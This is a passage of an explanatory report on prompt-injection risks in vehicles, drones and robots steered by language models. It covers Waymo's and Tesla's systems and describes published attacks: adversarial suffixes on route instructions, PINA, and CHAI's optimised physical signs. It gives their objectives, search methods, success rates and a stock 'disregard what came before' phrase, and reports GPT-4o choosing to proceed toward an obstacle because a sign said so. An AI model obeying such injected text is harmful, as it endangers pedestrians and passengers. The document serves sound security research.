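# Security risks of robots, vehicles and drones steered by language models in public streets

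## Where language models sit in street vehicles and robots

Some machines on public streets now use language models to interpret what people tell them and what their cameras record. One robotaxi company uses such a model to recognise unusual scenes. A carmaker lets drivers set a destination by talking to a chatbot, and researchers have built drones and walking robots that accept instructions in ordinary sentences. This is a security risk because anyone who can change the words or images that reach the model may be able to change where the machine goes.

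A large language model (LLM) is trained on text to predict and produce language. In a vehicle or robot, it interprets instructions or plans actions. A vision-language model (VLM) also takes images, so it can read a street sign or describe a crash. Both work from a prompt, which is everything the model receives at one step: the task, the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and often a description of the surroundings.

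Prompt injection is an attack that places text, speech or images in a model's input so that the model treats them as instructions. It can work because the model processes the whole prompt as one sequence. Developers can mark which words came from the owner and which came from a web page, and train the model to respect the marks, but nothing in the sequence enforces the difference. If a restaurant's online listing contains a sentence directing the car somewhere else, the model processes that sentence in the same sequence as the passenger's request for dinner.

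### From a spoken request to the wheels

Suppose a passenger asks a car to go to the pharmacy by the station. Speech recognition software turns the request into text. Another program puts the text into a prompt, together with the car's location and perhaps a list of pharmacies from a map service. The language model then produces a reply in a format the navigation software can use, such as a single address.

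A part of the software called the planner then decides where to go or what to do next. It picks the roads, then uses the cameras and other sensors to choose a lane and a path for the next few seconds. Controllers convert the path into steering angle, motor torque and brake pressure. On a drone, they set the speed of each rotor.

In this example the LLM acts once, near the start, and supplies only an address. A bad output could send the car to the wrong pharmacy but could not make it swerve. If engineers place the model later in the chain, a bad output affects the car's movement more directly. Designs in use and in research differ mainly in where the model sits and how much other software stands between its output and the motors.

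### Four arrangements

In the simplest design, an LLM is given written directions and chooses the next turn. VELMA, a research agent that follows directions through street-level photographs, works this way. At each junction, software describes the scene in words and adds the description to the prompt, along with the directions and the moves so far. The model answers with a move, which becomes part of the next prompt, so one wrong turn can also mislead the model about where it is in the directions.

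In a second arrangement, a VLM advises a larger driving system. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, describes such a system in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*. A Sensor Fusion Encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data for quick reactions, while a Driving VLM uses camera data to interpret rare situations that require some knowledge of the world. Waymo trained the VLM using Gemini, Google's family of multimodal models, and fine-tuned it on its own driving data.

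The company's example is a vehicle on fire. The lanes around it may be clear, so a system that only looked for free space could drive straight past. The VLM can add a signal about what the scene means, which prompts the car to take a different route or turn around. This signal goes to a World Decoder rather than directly to the steering. The decoder also takes input from the other component, predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's trajectory, which a separate onboard layer then checks.

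Two details are relevant to security. First, the diagram that Tsui presented in *ML at Waymo* (2026) shows text prompts among the system's inputs, alongside the sensor data, and the VLM's outputs include text as well as numerical summaries of the scene. Waymo does not explain in either document who writes those prompts, or how far a single VLM signal can shift the final path. Second, Waymo says its full-scale models are too big to run on the vehicles, so it trains smaller "student" models to reproduce their behaviour and installs those instead. An attack that succeeds against a large Gemini-based model in a laboratory might therefore fail against the student model in the car, or the reverse, and only testing would show which.

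In a third arrangement, one model maps images and language directly to driving actions, skipping most of the intermediate steps. Vanhoucke's *Foundation models For autonomous driving* describes EMMA, a Waymo research model based on Gemini. EMMA takes camera images, a high-level command such as "turn left" from a routing program, and context such as the car's recent motion. It produces waypoints, the positions the car should pass through next. If misleading text in an image changes EMMA's output, it changes the planned path itself, though other software could still reject that path.

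Some driving models resemble language models without processing any language. Vanhoucke also describes MotionLM, which forecasts how several road users will move. Its architecture is similar to an LLM's, but its vocabulary consists of movements instead of words. Attackers therefore can't give it instructions in words, although false sensor data could still mislead it.

The fourth arrangement is a voice assistant that passes a passenger's requests to the car. Tesla uses Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok could not control any vehicle function when Tesla added it in July 2025, according to Electrek's *Tesla’s 2026 Summer Update* (2026). An update that began reaching customers on December 8, 2025 let Grok add and edit navigation destinations, so drivers could add, remove or reorder stops during a trip without touching the screen. Drive Tesla Canada's *2025.44.25.1 Release Notes*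 (2025) gives the example of asking for a charging station within walking distance of a coffee shop.

The effect of Grok's route changes depends on whether the car is using Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, Tesla's driver-assistance system. FSD steers, changes lanes and, according to Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* page, selects forks to follow the navigation route, while the driver must remain attentive. Tesla North noted in *Tesla's New Grok Feature Lets You Drive by Voice* (2025) that a car with FSD enabled will drive to the destination Grok has set. The driver still starts FSD by hand, with a button on the screen or steering wheel, according to the release notes in Tessie's *Version 2026.27.200*. But if FSD is already running when Grok edits the route, the car presumably follows the new one.

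Tesla's own description of what Grok can control is confusing. In April 2026, Tesla still stated on its *Grok* support page that Grok "does not issue commands to your vehicle", four months after Grok had started setting destinations. Either the page was out of date or Tesla does not count a destination as a command. The release notes in Tessie's *Version 2026.20.6.3* are more exact, stating that Grok did not support voice commands for car controls "other than navigation". That exception matters for security because a car under FSD drives to whatever destination is set in the navigation. Electrek reported that the summer 2026 update then let Grok make phone calls and control music, climate and the glovebox, none of which steers the car.

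### Whether spoken control of driving has shipped

In June 2026 Musk estimated that drivers would be able to use Grok to control FSD by voice, and not only navigation, in about three months, according to *特斯拉正开发Grok语音控制FSD功能，未来可像与司机对话般指挥自动驾驶* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. In July Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, replied "Working on it" to a driver who wanted to talk to FSD as one would to a chauffeur. The article suggests that drivers might tell the car to turn left at the stop sign ahead instead of going straight, or to park at Costco well away from other vehicles. At the time, drivers could sometimes get FSD to take a different way at a junction by switching on the turn signal early.

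The feature does not appear to have shipped by late November 2026. Tesla's support pages can't confirm this, because the relevant statements date from February and April, before the promised date. The summer release notes expand Grok's functions only inside the cabin. The best later evidence is a November 22 report on the newest FSD version, which was then reaching early-access users. *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* (Nedelea) does not list spoken driving commands among that version's features. One tester found that even tapping a different parking space on the screen did nothing, and had to switch to manual driving, select the space and then re-engage FSD. A news summary could omit a feature, so this is weaker evidence than a denial from Tesla, but it fits a product in which occupants still direct the car mostly by setting a destination.

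If Tesla does release the feature, Grok will have a different role, handling instructions about the car's next movement, such as "Turn left at the stop sign." FSD and the supervising driver would have much less time to catch a mistaken or malicious instruction of this kind than a wrong address.

### Which arrangements carry the public

Waymo's advisory VLM and Tesla's voice assistant are both part of services the public uses. Waymo had driven more than 170 million miles without a human driver through December 2025, according to Tsui. That total covers the whole driving system, and Waymo does not specify how many of those miles involved the Driving VLM, so it is poor evidence about the VLM alone. Tesla's assistant runs in customers' own cars, with a human driver responsible throughout. Tesla has also released it in Britain and the rest of Europe, where drivers can change routes by voice while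 driving, according to The Independent's *Tesla rolls out Grok AI assistant to UK and Europe in latest update*.

VELMA and EMMA are research systems, and Vanhoucke presents EMMA's results on academic benchmarks. Waymo contrasts its deployed approach with "pure end-to-end" designs, partly because its own model produces explicit lists of objects and road features that other software can check. Outside research, however, the Chinese carmakers Li Auto and XPeng have marketed driver-assistance software that they call vision-language-action models, a name for systems that turn images and language into movement.

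For delivery robots and emergency drones in regular service, there seems to be no public account as specific as Waymo's of where a language model sits. A delivery company might use an LLM to answer customers' messages, and a police force might use a VLM to describe drone footage to a dispatcher, without either model influencing the planner. A demonstration of a drone obeying a spoken sentence does not show that any fire service flies one like it. Until operators publish more, the risks to these machines have to be inferred from research prototypes and from how the arrangements work.

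### Three kinds of error

A wrong output from the model can send a machine to the wrong place, make it move incorrectly or give it the wrong job, and the damage differs in each case.

- A route error means going the wrong way. A car turns right at a junction where the directions meant left, and it may drive perfectly safely down the wrong street.
- A manoeuvre error is the wrong immediate movement, as when a car pulls away from a crossing while a pedestrian is still on it.
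- A mission error means pursuing the wrong goal or target. A drone on its way to search a burning building for survivors searches the building next door.

The arrangement limits which of these errors a language model can cause directly. An assistant that only sets destinations can cause a route error, or a mission error if it picks the wrong destination altogether, but other software controls braking and steering. A model like EMMA can cause a manoeuvre error because it produces the path. Waymo's VLM falls somewhere between the two. If it mistook an ordinary truck for a burning one, the vehicle would probably take a needless detour. Turning around on a busy road is also a manoeuvre, though, and other software would have to carry it out safely.

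Mission errors can be difficult for the machine's other software to detect. For example, a collision-avoidance system that detects pedestrians in the machine's path has no way to detect that the machine is heading to the wrong address.

### How instructions get in

An attacker can target a machine that accepts words from outside without breaking into its software. Those words can arrive through five main channels, each of which has a legitimate use.

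The operator is the company or agency that runs the machine, including its dispatchers. It writes the standing instructions and can send new tasks. In EMMA, the high-level command comes from a routing program, so anyone who controlled that program could change the command without altering the model.

Passengers tell the car where to go and change their minds, and the person speaking may not be the one responsible for the car. Tesla's manual page *Voice Commands* explains that passengers can wake the car's older voice assistant, which is separate from Grok, by saying "Hey Tesla" once someone has enabled the option. A passenger's online accounts add another source of input. In September 2026 Tesla began letting subscribers to the SuperGrok Heavy plan use Grok in the car with email, calendars and ordering services such as Uber Eats, according to The News International's *Tesla adds Grok AI assistant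 to cars for hands-free tasks* (2026). If the assistant processes an email from a stranger and can set a destination in the same conversation, the email has a possible path to the navigation system. Whether it could get that far depends on safeguards that outsiders cannot judge from a feature list.

Map data includes place names, entrances, road closures and business listings. To answer a request for the best Thai restaurant nearby, an assistant needs descriptions of restaurants, and restaurants and their customers write many of these. Map data can also change a route without containing any language. Nedelea reports that navigation in FSD V15 learns from the routes other Teslas take at the start and end of their trips.

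People nearby can speak or gesture to the machine, and sometimes it should comply. Vanhoucke shows an example in which a VLM, given a photograph of an overturned car, generated advice to slow down, be ready to stop and pay close attention to the emergency workers "and any instructions they may give". This advice is sensible for a driver, but a robot following it would have to tell a firefighter from someone in a similar jacket.

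The last channel is text in view, which covers road signs, shop fronts, screens and the lettering on vans. In a physical prompt injection, an attacker delivers the injection through the surroundings, with a printed sign or a spoken phrase, and needs no access to the software. Engineers cannot simply block this channel. In another of Vanhoucke's examples, a user asks a VLM whether it is legal to park in a particular spot on a Wednesday at 4 p.m., and the model replies that parking is allowed for up to an hour. A car that ignored all writing in the street could not answer that question and would miss the notice about a closed road.

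## Attacks on written route instructions

An attacker can misdirect a machine that follows written directions by adding text to them. *How Secure Are Large Language Models (LLMs) for Navigation in Urban Environments?* (Wen, Liang and colleagues, 2024) was the first study to test this on language models that navigate city streets. The researchers added an adversarial suffix, a string chosen to make the model answer wrongly. In one test, this reduced the share of routes their best system completed from 24.5% to 3.9%.

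This study tested models from 2023 on photographs of streets, so its exact figures are now mostly of historical interest. Its method is still worth studying closely because later attacks on navigation share several of its limits.

### How VELMA turns a street into a prompt

The main target was VELMA, a street-navigation agent (Schumann, Zhu and colleagues, 2023). Its language model cannot process images, so it relies on other software to describe the street.

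Before the trip, GPT-3 lists the landmarks in the directions, such as a bank or a blue bench. At each position, an image-matching model called CLIP compares each landmark's name with five views of the street, from left to right. CLIP scores some kinds of landmark higher than others wherever the camera points, so VELMA compares each score with that landmark's average across about 20,000 panoramas from the training area. If the score is more than 3.5 standard deviations above the average, VELMA treats the landmark as visible and adds a sentence such as "There is a park on your left." At a junction, it also adds the number of streets that meet there.

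The prompt at step t joins these pieces in order:

xₜ = [task, directions, o₁, 1, a₁, o₂, 2, a₂, …, oₜ, t]

Each o is a description of the surroundings, and each a is an action the model has already chosen. The model then picks its next action:

aₜ = argmax P(w | xₜ), for w in {forward, left, right, turn around, stop}

P(w | xₜ) is the probability that the model assigns to w as the next word, given the prompt xₜ, and "argmax" selects the action with the highest probability. The cycle repeats until the model selects the stop action, which takes about 40 steps on an average route.

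VELMA's prompt includes the directions at every step, so an attacker who adds a string to them once can affect every decision on the route. VELMA also depends heavily on the directions. When Schumann and colleagues trained a version that received no descriptions of visible landmarks, it still completed 37.8% of the development routes in one dataset, compared with 41.3% for the version that received them. In a second dataset, the figures were 15.0% and 23.4%.

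### How the attack finds a suffix

Suppose the correct action at a junction is to turn right, and the model gives "right" a probability of 0.6 and "forward" a probability of 0.3. The attacker's suffix only has to make "forward" more likely than "right", and VELMA will go straight on and miss the turn.

Wen and colleagues, who call their method the Navigational Prompt Suffix attack, measure its progress with a loss function:

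L(xₜ, aₜ) = −log P(aₜ | xₜ)

Here aₜ is the correct action, and the loss is small when the model is confident in it. In the example the loss is 0.51, and if a suffix cuts the probability of "right" to 0.25, the loss rises to 1.39. The attacker should therefore look for a suffix that makes the loss as large as possible. Equation 5 in the paper does the reverse:

min L(xₜ ⊕ s, aₜ), over all suffixes s

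The symbol ⊕ joins the suffix s to the prompt. As written, the equation gives the suffix that makes the correct action most likely, although the stated aim is to make it unlikely. It would match that aim if "min" were "max", or if aₜ stood for a wrong action that the attacker wanted. The second explanation is perhaps likelier, since the paper's later equations also minimise the loss, as do many attacks that push a chatbot towards a particular reply.

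The search is harder than one on images because text is made of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an attacker can't change a token slightly the way they can darken a pixel. Wen and colleagues use the model's gradients, which estimate how each possible swap would change the loss, to list promising replacements for the tokens in the suffix. They try a random sample of these and keep the one with the best result. Computing gradients requires the model's internal values, so they ran the search on two models whose values researchers could obtain: Meta's LLaMA, and Vicuna, a chatbot that another group built from LLaMA.

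### What happened to the routes

The Touchdown and Map2seq datasets both use Google Street View photographs of Manhattan. People wrote Touchdown's directions while following the route in Street View. Map2seq's writers worked from a map, and other people then checked their directions against the photographs. Map2seq trips also start with the agent facing the right way, which makes them easier.

Wen and colleagues used three metrics. Task completion is the share of trips that end at the goal or one position away. Key point accuracy is the share of correct decisions at junctions. Shortest-path distance is how far the agent still has to go when it stops, so lower is better.

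The table shows task completion, with the relative change from the unattacked result in brackets. VELMA-FT and VELMA-RBL use a version of LLaMA fine-tuned on street directions, and VELMA-RBL also learned from routes it had chosen itself. The GPT versions had no such training and received two worked examples in the prompt.

| Version of VELMA | Dataset | No attack | Suffix from LLaMA | Suffix from Vicuna |
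|---|---|---|---|---|
| VELMA-RBL | Touchdown | 24.5% | 3.9% (−84%) | 11.2% (−54%) |
| VELMA-RBL | Map2seq | 42.5% | 11.4% (−73%) | 11.5% (−73%) |
| VELMA-FT | Touchdown | 21.2% | 8.0% (−62%) | 10.3% (−51%) |
| VELMA-FT | Map2seq | 38.5% | 3.8% (−90%) | 15.6% (−59%) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Touchdown | 6.2% | 3.0% (−52%) | 4.5% (−27%) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Map2seq | 7.5% | 3.5% (−53%) | 4.5% (−40%) |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Touchdown | 10.0% | 3.8% (−62%) | not tested |

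Most of the other metrics also worsened. With the LLaMA suffix, VELMA-RBL's key point accuracy on Touchdown fell from 55.1% to 14.9%, and its distance from the goal rose from 15.6 to 28.9.

The changes in the table are calculated from the raw values, because some of the percentages that Wen and colleagues printed do not match them. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on Touchdown, they report that the LLaMA suffix increased the distance from the goal by 23.87%, but their raw values, 26.0 and 27.5, give an increase of only 5.8%. They also report a 55.88% fall in task completion, which should be 51.6%. The printed percentages were probably calculated from the unattacked GPT-3 results that Schumann and colleagues had published earlier, which were 22.2 for distance and 6.8% for completion, because they fit that baseline. The correction matters most for distance, because the attack hardly changed how far from the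 goal GPT-3.5 Turbo stopped.

The GPT results are the best evidence that a suffix can transfer between models. OpenAI had not released the weights of either GPT model, yet a suffix made on LLaMA cut GPT-4 Turbo's key point accuracy from 38.7% to 17.8%. Transfer from Vicuna to LLaMA is less surprising because the two are closely related. The paper's "white-box" label is a little loose because it covers any LLaMA suffix used on a LLaMA-based system, including VELMA-RBL, whose fine-tuning had changed the weights that the search relied on.

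The results table does not include a random string of the same length for comparison. Meaningless text might confuse these models without optimisation, so it is hard to know how much of the damage the optimisation caused.

### A second system, LM-Nav

Wen and colleagues also tried a LLaMA suffix on LM-Nav, which uses its language model differently. *LM-Nav* (2022) describes how GPT-3 extracts landmarks from the instructions, CLIP matches them to images, and a navigation model called ViNG moves the robot. The original project drove a real robot outdoors.

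With the suffix, LM-Nav's success rate fell from 0.8 to 0.1 in a small environment and from 0.8 to 0.3 in a larger one. Each environment seems to have had ten instructions, which would mean successes fell from eight to one and from eight to three. The attack study reports success rates and route maps but does not describe driving the robot, so it is not evidence of an attack on a real machine. The results do suggest that an attacker can do serious damage even when the model acts only once, at the start. If the suffix corrupts the list of landmarks, the rest of the system can work correctly and still take the robot to the wrong places.

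### Rewording the prompt as a defence

In the same study, Wen and colleagues propose a defence called Navigational Prompt Engineering, which adds wording to the prompt to keep the model focused on the navigation task. They tried asking the model to think step by step, to make a plan and then carry it out, and to play a role.

Role-play wording worked best against the attack for VELMA-RBL. With the suffix still in place, it raised task completion from 3.9% to 12.8% on Touchdown and from 11.4% to 29.0% on Map2seq, recovering roughly 43% and 57% of the loss caused by the attack. With step-by-step wording, completion rose to only 6.1% and 17.1%. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on Map2seq, step-by-step wording worked better, raising completion from 3.5% to 5.3%, compared with 4.0% for role-play.

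The paper overstates some of the gains. It reports that role-play improved VELMA-FT's task completion by 463% on both datasets. The raw values support this only for Map2seq, where completion rose from 3.8% to 21.4%, still well below the 38.5% achieved without an attack. On Touchdown, completion rose from 8.0% to 12.9%, an improvement of 61%.

A bigger problem is that nobody tested the defence against an attacker who adapts to it. Wen and colleagues used suffixes they had already made by attacking LLaMA. An attacker who knew or guessed the role-play wording could include it in the prompt while searching for a suffix that works despite it. Wen and colleagues also give no results for the role-play wording without an attack, so some of the recovery might come from role-play making the models better at navigation in general. The 12.8% and 29.0% figures are therefore probably optimistic for a determined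 attacker.

### PINA

*PINA* (Liu, He and colleagues, January 2026) describes an attack in which the attacker builds a simulator that resembles the target system, tests a piece of text on it, and revises the text based on the results. The attack does not need gradients from the target.

Two components guide the revisions. The first runs the simulated agent and combines several measures, including route length, distance from the target and success rate, into a single score. The second uses a small model, Llama 2 7B, to compare the predicted next words with and without the injected text. For each position it calculates the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, and then takes the average:

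D = average of Σ P′(v) log [P′(v) / P(v)]

P(v) is the probability of token v under the original instruction, P′(v) is its probability after the injection, and the sum is over all possible tokens. D is zero if the injection leaves these probabilities unchanged. The component also identifies the words that shift the predictions most. The software turns these results into suggestions, such as keeping an influential word or adding a distracting phrase, and writes a new version. It stops when the score is high enough or it reaches the maximum number of rounds.

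The repeated trials seem to account for most of the attack's success. When Liu and colleagues removed the word-probability component, the attack success rate on an indoor agent fell only from 75% to 69.25%.

That indoor agent was NavGPT, which follows directions through buildings. Liu and colleagues developed their attack text on a version of NavGPT running GPT-3.5 Turbo. The attack succeeded in 75% of trials with either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. They then used the text on an outdoor aerial agent and reported a 100% success rate. The headline average of 87.5% is the mean of these two rates.

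These rates depend on what counts as success. Without an attack, the outdoor agent always reached its target, so even a small deviation counted as a failed mission. The actual deviations were large, and the agent's navigation error, its greatest distance from the reference path, rose from zero to 81.55. Indoors, an attack counted as successful if it lowered a score combining success with path efficiency by a large enough amount. NavGPT with GPT-3.5 was already a poor navigator, and PINA raised its navigation error only from 8.49 to 8.76.

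PINA beat four simpler injections. One of these, which just tells the model to disregard what came before, succeeded in about 19% of trials on NavGPT with GPT-3.5 and 6% with GPT-4, but in almost 85% on the outdoor agent. An attacker targeting that agent would hardly have needed an optimisation program. The difference also suggests that an attack's success rate on one navigation system is a poor guide to its success rate on another.

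Liu and colleagues also tested a lightweight defence that adds a reminder of the agent's original goal to each instruction. Attack success fell from 75% to 68.8%. They do not give the number of trials, but the indoor rates in their main comparison are all consistent with 16 trials. If this test also used 16, the drop is a difference of one trial.

### Tests on newer models

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are now several generations old, and apparently no one has published a test of the Navigational Prompt Suffix attack or PINA on the leading models of late 2026. The closest recent evidence comes from simpler tasks.

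In *RIPA*, Dorzhiev (2026) told a simulated wheeled robot to move to one zone and added text redirecting it to another. Llama 3.3 70B sent the robot to the wrong zone in every run, for all three versions of the added text, as did Gemma 3n, a model with about 4 billion parameters. Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B never followed the plainest version but always followed the other two. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the newest of the five models, followed one version in 61% of runs.

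Dorzhiev concludes that size does not predict resistance, but the study tested only one model of each size, so differences in training could explain the results. Each rate comes from 100 runs, but the settings removed most of the randomness from the model's replies, so the runs were nearly repeats of the same test. The rates show how reliably a model responds to three particular sentences, but they are much weaker evidence of how it would respond to other wording.

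Newer navigation tests have also turned to other kinds of attack. *AdvNav* (2026) reports attack success rates of 66% with Qwen3-VL and 87% with GPT-4V on an indoor agent, from altering the camera images rather than the instructions.

### What the attacker must already control

All the attacks on written instructions assume that the attacker can put text into the prompt. Wen and colleagues do not explain how someone would do this to a working robot. *When Prompts Control Robots* (Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi, 2026) gives some examples, such as a compromised task queue or a corrupted message from another program. In the paper's simulated kitchen, injected text could make robots controlled by GPT-4o-mini carry out harmful actions and could spread from one robot to others through a shared prompt.

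An attacker who controls a delivery company's task queue can often just change the address. This is simpler than optimising a suffix, and it sends the robot where the attacker wants, whereas the suffix attack and PINA aim to make the agent fail. A suffix makes more sense for someone who can write only part of the prompt, such as a customer adding a delivery note or a business editing its map listing. Someone on the street might use a readable sign instead.

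The other main limit is that the systems navigated poorly even when they weren't attacked. VELMA-RBL failed on about 75% of Touchdown routes and 57% of Map2seq routes without an added suffix. Companies would not use a system this unreliable for deliveries, even if it were secure. The attack cut the GPT-3.5 version's success rate on Touchdown by about half, which amounts to roughly three more failures per hundred routes.

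Later systems are better but still far from reliable. *Mem4Nav* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a memory system to another street-navigation agent and reached 48.5% on Touchdown and 60.4% on Map2seq, though possibly not on the same test routes. Dalal, Mishra and colleagues (2025) found in *Can MLLMs Find Their Way in a City?* that leading models performed poorly on the harder task of covering about two kilometres without written directions.

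It is unclear whether better navigators would be easier or harder to mislead. A model that uses street images well might detect that its directions no longer fit the surroundings, but it might also follow written text more faithfully, including the attacker's. LM-Nav is a closer comparison than VELMA for a voice assistant like Tesla's, because in both LM-Nav and the assistant the language model acts on the instructions once and leaves the driving to other components.

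## Signs, speech and codes read as commands

A stranger on the pavement usually can't edit a robot's written instructions but can hold up a sign in front of its camera. In experiments, signs have led models to send a small car towards an obstacle, a simulated drone to an unsafe roof and a police drone after the wrong vehicle. Spoken phrases and a QR code have also changed how a real walking robot behaved. All of these attacks exploit a street machine's need to act on words in its surroundings.

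### Why the machine cannot ignore writing

Drivers must obey some of the writing they see on a street. If a road worker turns a board from "Slow" to "Stop", a car that ignores it may hit someone. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) cites online videos of autonomous vehicles struggling with flaggers, the workers who direct traffic around roadworks.

A genuine sign and a malicious one can carry the same words. Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026) call this problem "trust boundary confusion" in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* and illustrate it with the words "TURN RIGHT". The words guide a car around a hazard when they appear next to a roadblock, but on a parking sign they have nothing to do with the car's trip. On a sign that an attacker has put near a cliff, they could send the car over the edge. The camera records all three signs as pixels, with no information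 about who put them there.

Chang and colleagues tested a model on edited street photographs. A billboard with a right-turn message made the model turn right when the user had told it to drive ahead. When the user told it to drive forward in a photograph with a "Road Closed" sign, it kept driving. These are single examples, so they don't show how often either mistake happens.

Removing all the writing isn't a solution, because some of it is useful. In a separate test, Chang and colleagues added messages to pictures that a GPT-4o agent was editing. The agent followed 7.8% of the misleading messages and 55.9% of the helpful ones, such as copyright warnings. A filter that removed any visible instruction cut both figures to zero. A car with such a filter would ignore closure notices as well as malicious billboards.

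### How a sign becomes part of the prompt

A VLM has one component that converts the camera image into numbers and another that does the same for the written prompt. Both sets of numbers go into a language model, which produces the answer. Burbano and colleagues write this as:

y = f_l(f_v(I), f_t(p))

I is the image, p is the written prompt, f_v and f_t convert them into a shared form, and f_l is the language model that produces the output y. The words on a sign in the image reach f_l in much the same form as the operator's words, so a sign raises the same problem as a sentence hidden in a restaurant's listing.

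Writing can also mislead a model without giving an order. In a typographic attack, someone puts a false label on an object, and the model identifies the object by the label instead of its appearance. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, cites a benchmark of 99 vision-language models in which such text reduced accuracy by an average of 26%. A false label can be as useful to an attacker as a false command when a machine is looking for a particular building or car.

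### CHAI: choosing the words and the colours

CHAI, short for "command hijacking against embodied AI", is the most detailed published study of signs used against vehicles and drones. Burbano and colleagues assume that the attacker can put a sign in the machine's view but cannot touch the machine or break into its software. The attacker doesn't know the model's internal values but can send it test images and read its answers. The attacker also knows the machine's task and its system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. That last assumption is strong, although system prompts sometimes leak.

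The attacker knows roughly where the machine will be but not exactly what its camera will record, so the sign has to work from several viewpoints. CHAI searches for the sign that succeeds on the most images:

max over π of Σᵢ 1[f(p, g(Iᵢ, π)) = yᵢ]

π stands for the sign's wording and appearance, g adds the sign to image Iᵢ, and yᵢ is the answer the attacker wants. The bracket equals 1 when the model f gives that answer and 0 otherwise, so a sign that works on 15 of 20 photographs scores higher than one that works on 9.

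The search has two stages. First, another language model suggests short phrases and receives feedback on which ones worked. An optimiser then tries combinations of phrase and colour, focusing on the kinds that succeed. The method could also vary a sign's size and position, but Burbano and colleagues varied only wording and colour to limit the number of queries.

They tested three tasks:

- In the landing task, a drone must choose between an empty roof and a crowded one. The attacker puts a sign on the crowded roof.
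- In the driving task, a system called DriveLM asks a VLM a series of questions about six camera views and then chooses an action, such as braking or turning left. The attacker wants an unsafe action, such as driving into a crossing while people are on it.
- In the vehicle search, a police drone runs CloudTrack, which uses one model to find cars and a VLM to decide which car matches a description. The attacker puts lettering on a decoy.

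The landing and search images came from a simulator. The driving images were real street photographs with signs added digitally, so no car moved in that test.

The table gives the attack success rate for GPT-4o and for InternVL, a smaller model that can run on a vehicle's own hardware. SceneTAP is an earlier method that designs a separate sign for each image. The "new images" are ones CHAI had not used in its search.

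| Task | Model | No sign | SceneTAP | CHAI | No sign, new images | CHAI, new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | GPT-4o | 0% | 6.25% | 72.75% | 0% | 71.38% |
| Drone landing | InternVL | 15.50% | 26.50% | 66.43% | 21.88% | 52.22% |
| Driving | GPT-4o | 6.22% | 55.67% | 81.78% | 2.08% | 81.92% |
| Driving | InternVL | 29.41% | 47.67% | 54.74% | 33.08% | 51.25% |
| Vehicle search | GPT-4o | 0% | 77.00% | 92.00% | 0% | 91.00% |
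| Vehicle search | InternVL | 14.50% | 42.50% | 92.50% | 15.00% | 66.50% |

The GPT-4o results are strong because the model rarely gave the attacker's answer without a sign, and the attack worked about as well on new images as on the ones used to design it. The InternVL driving result is much weaker. On new images, InternVL gave the attacker's answer a third of the time even without a sign, and the sign added about 18 percentage points, with a margin of error of roughly 15 points on each figure. Burbano and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o was easier to attack on new images because it is better at reading text. If so, making a car better at understanding closure notices could also make it easier to misdirect.

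Only the driving attack relied mainly on commands. The landing sign falsely stated that the roof was safe, and the lettering in the vehicle search falsely identified a civilian car as a police car. A filter that detects only commands would probably miss both.

The vehicle search also shows why it helps an attacker to know the prompt. In one example without an attack, the model would not confirm that a police cruiser belonged to the Santa Cruz police, because it had no markings. The attacker's lettering supplied the evidence that the prompt instructed the model to find.

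### What made the signs work

Wording mattered most, but colour sometimes made a large difference. On the landing task with GPT-4o, CHAI's phrases succeeded 25.5% of the time in plain colours such as black and white, and 72.75% of the time when the optimiser also chose the colours. In the vehicle search, success rose only from 86.54% to 92%. Alvaro Cardenas, one of the study's leaders, acknowledges in UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* that nobody knows quite why colour has this effect.

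Burbano and colleagues also tried optimising the colours without choosing the best phrase, and success on the landing task fell to 6.3%. This comparison probably exaggerates the importance of wording, because for landing and vehicle search they deliberately used a phrase other than the best one.

Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also changed GPT-4o's driving decisions in individual examples. An attacker could therefore choose a language that most people nearby do not read. With artificial rain added to the images, GPT-4o still chose the crowded roof 72% of the time and the decoy car about 80% of the time.

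A conventional adversarial patch, a computed pattern with no readable message, did much worse than CHAI on the landing task. It succeeded 10% of the time when it covered 5.5% of the image, and 40% of the time when it covered 64%. Burbano and colleagues tested the patches on a different model, LLaVA, so the comparison with CHAI is only approximate. Still, far more attackers could put up a poster than could cover most of a drone's view.

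### From still images to moving machines

A wrong answer about one image might not matter if the machine looks again a second later and corrects itself. Burbano and colleagues tested this by running the landing task in closed loop, meaning that the drone's movements changed what its camera recorded next. In the flight simulator AirSim, the drone had to choose between a clear roof and one covered in debris. It always landed on the clear roof when there was no sign, but landed on the debris-covered roof in 92% of runs when that roof had a sign on it.

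The model's stated reason for choosing the roof with the sign was that the sign clearly indicated it was safe, although its explanation also described the other roof as apparently empty. The model treated a written claim as better evidence than the absence of visible obstacles.

The researchers ran the physical test with a small robotic car in the corridors of a university building. They placed a second robotic vehicle in its path, so the correct decision was to stop, and printed signs intended to make the model choose to proceed. GPT-4o chose to proceed in 4.28% of cases with no sign, 87.76% with the sign on the obstacle, and 92.50% with the sign to one side. InternVL's rates for the same conditions were 17.40%, 54.29% and 42.14%.

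These percentages come from photographs taken with the car's camera, so they measure decisions rather than collisions. UC Santa Cruz reports that the signs also overrode the car's navigation while it drove inside the building, but gives no separate success rate for those drives. In the trials without an attack, the researchers removed the objects that held the signs, and they report no trials with a blank or irrelevant sign. An irrelevant sign probably wouldn't make GPT-4o drive into an obstacle, but testing one would have shown how much of the effect came from the words.

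In an example from Burbano and colleagues, GPT-4o identified the vehicle ahead, read the sign and wrote that moving forward could cause a collision. It still chose to proceed, explaining that the sign suggested "it is safe to move forward". In a driving example, the model identified pedestrians but still chose to turn left across their path.

A model's written reasons do not always reflect how it reached its answer, so these explanations are limited evidence of what went wrong inside it. They still show that better hazard recognition alone may not prevent the attack, because GPT-4o had recognised the hazard but gave more weight to the sign.

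### Other measurements from 2026

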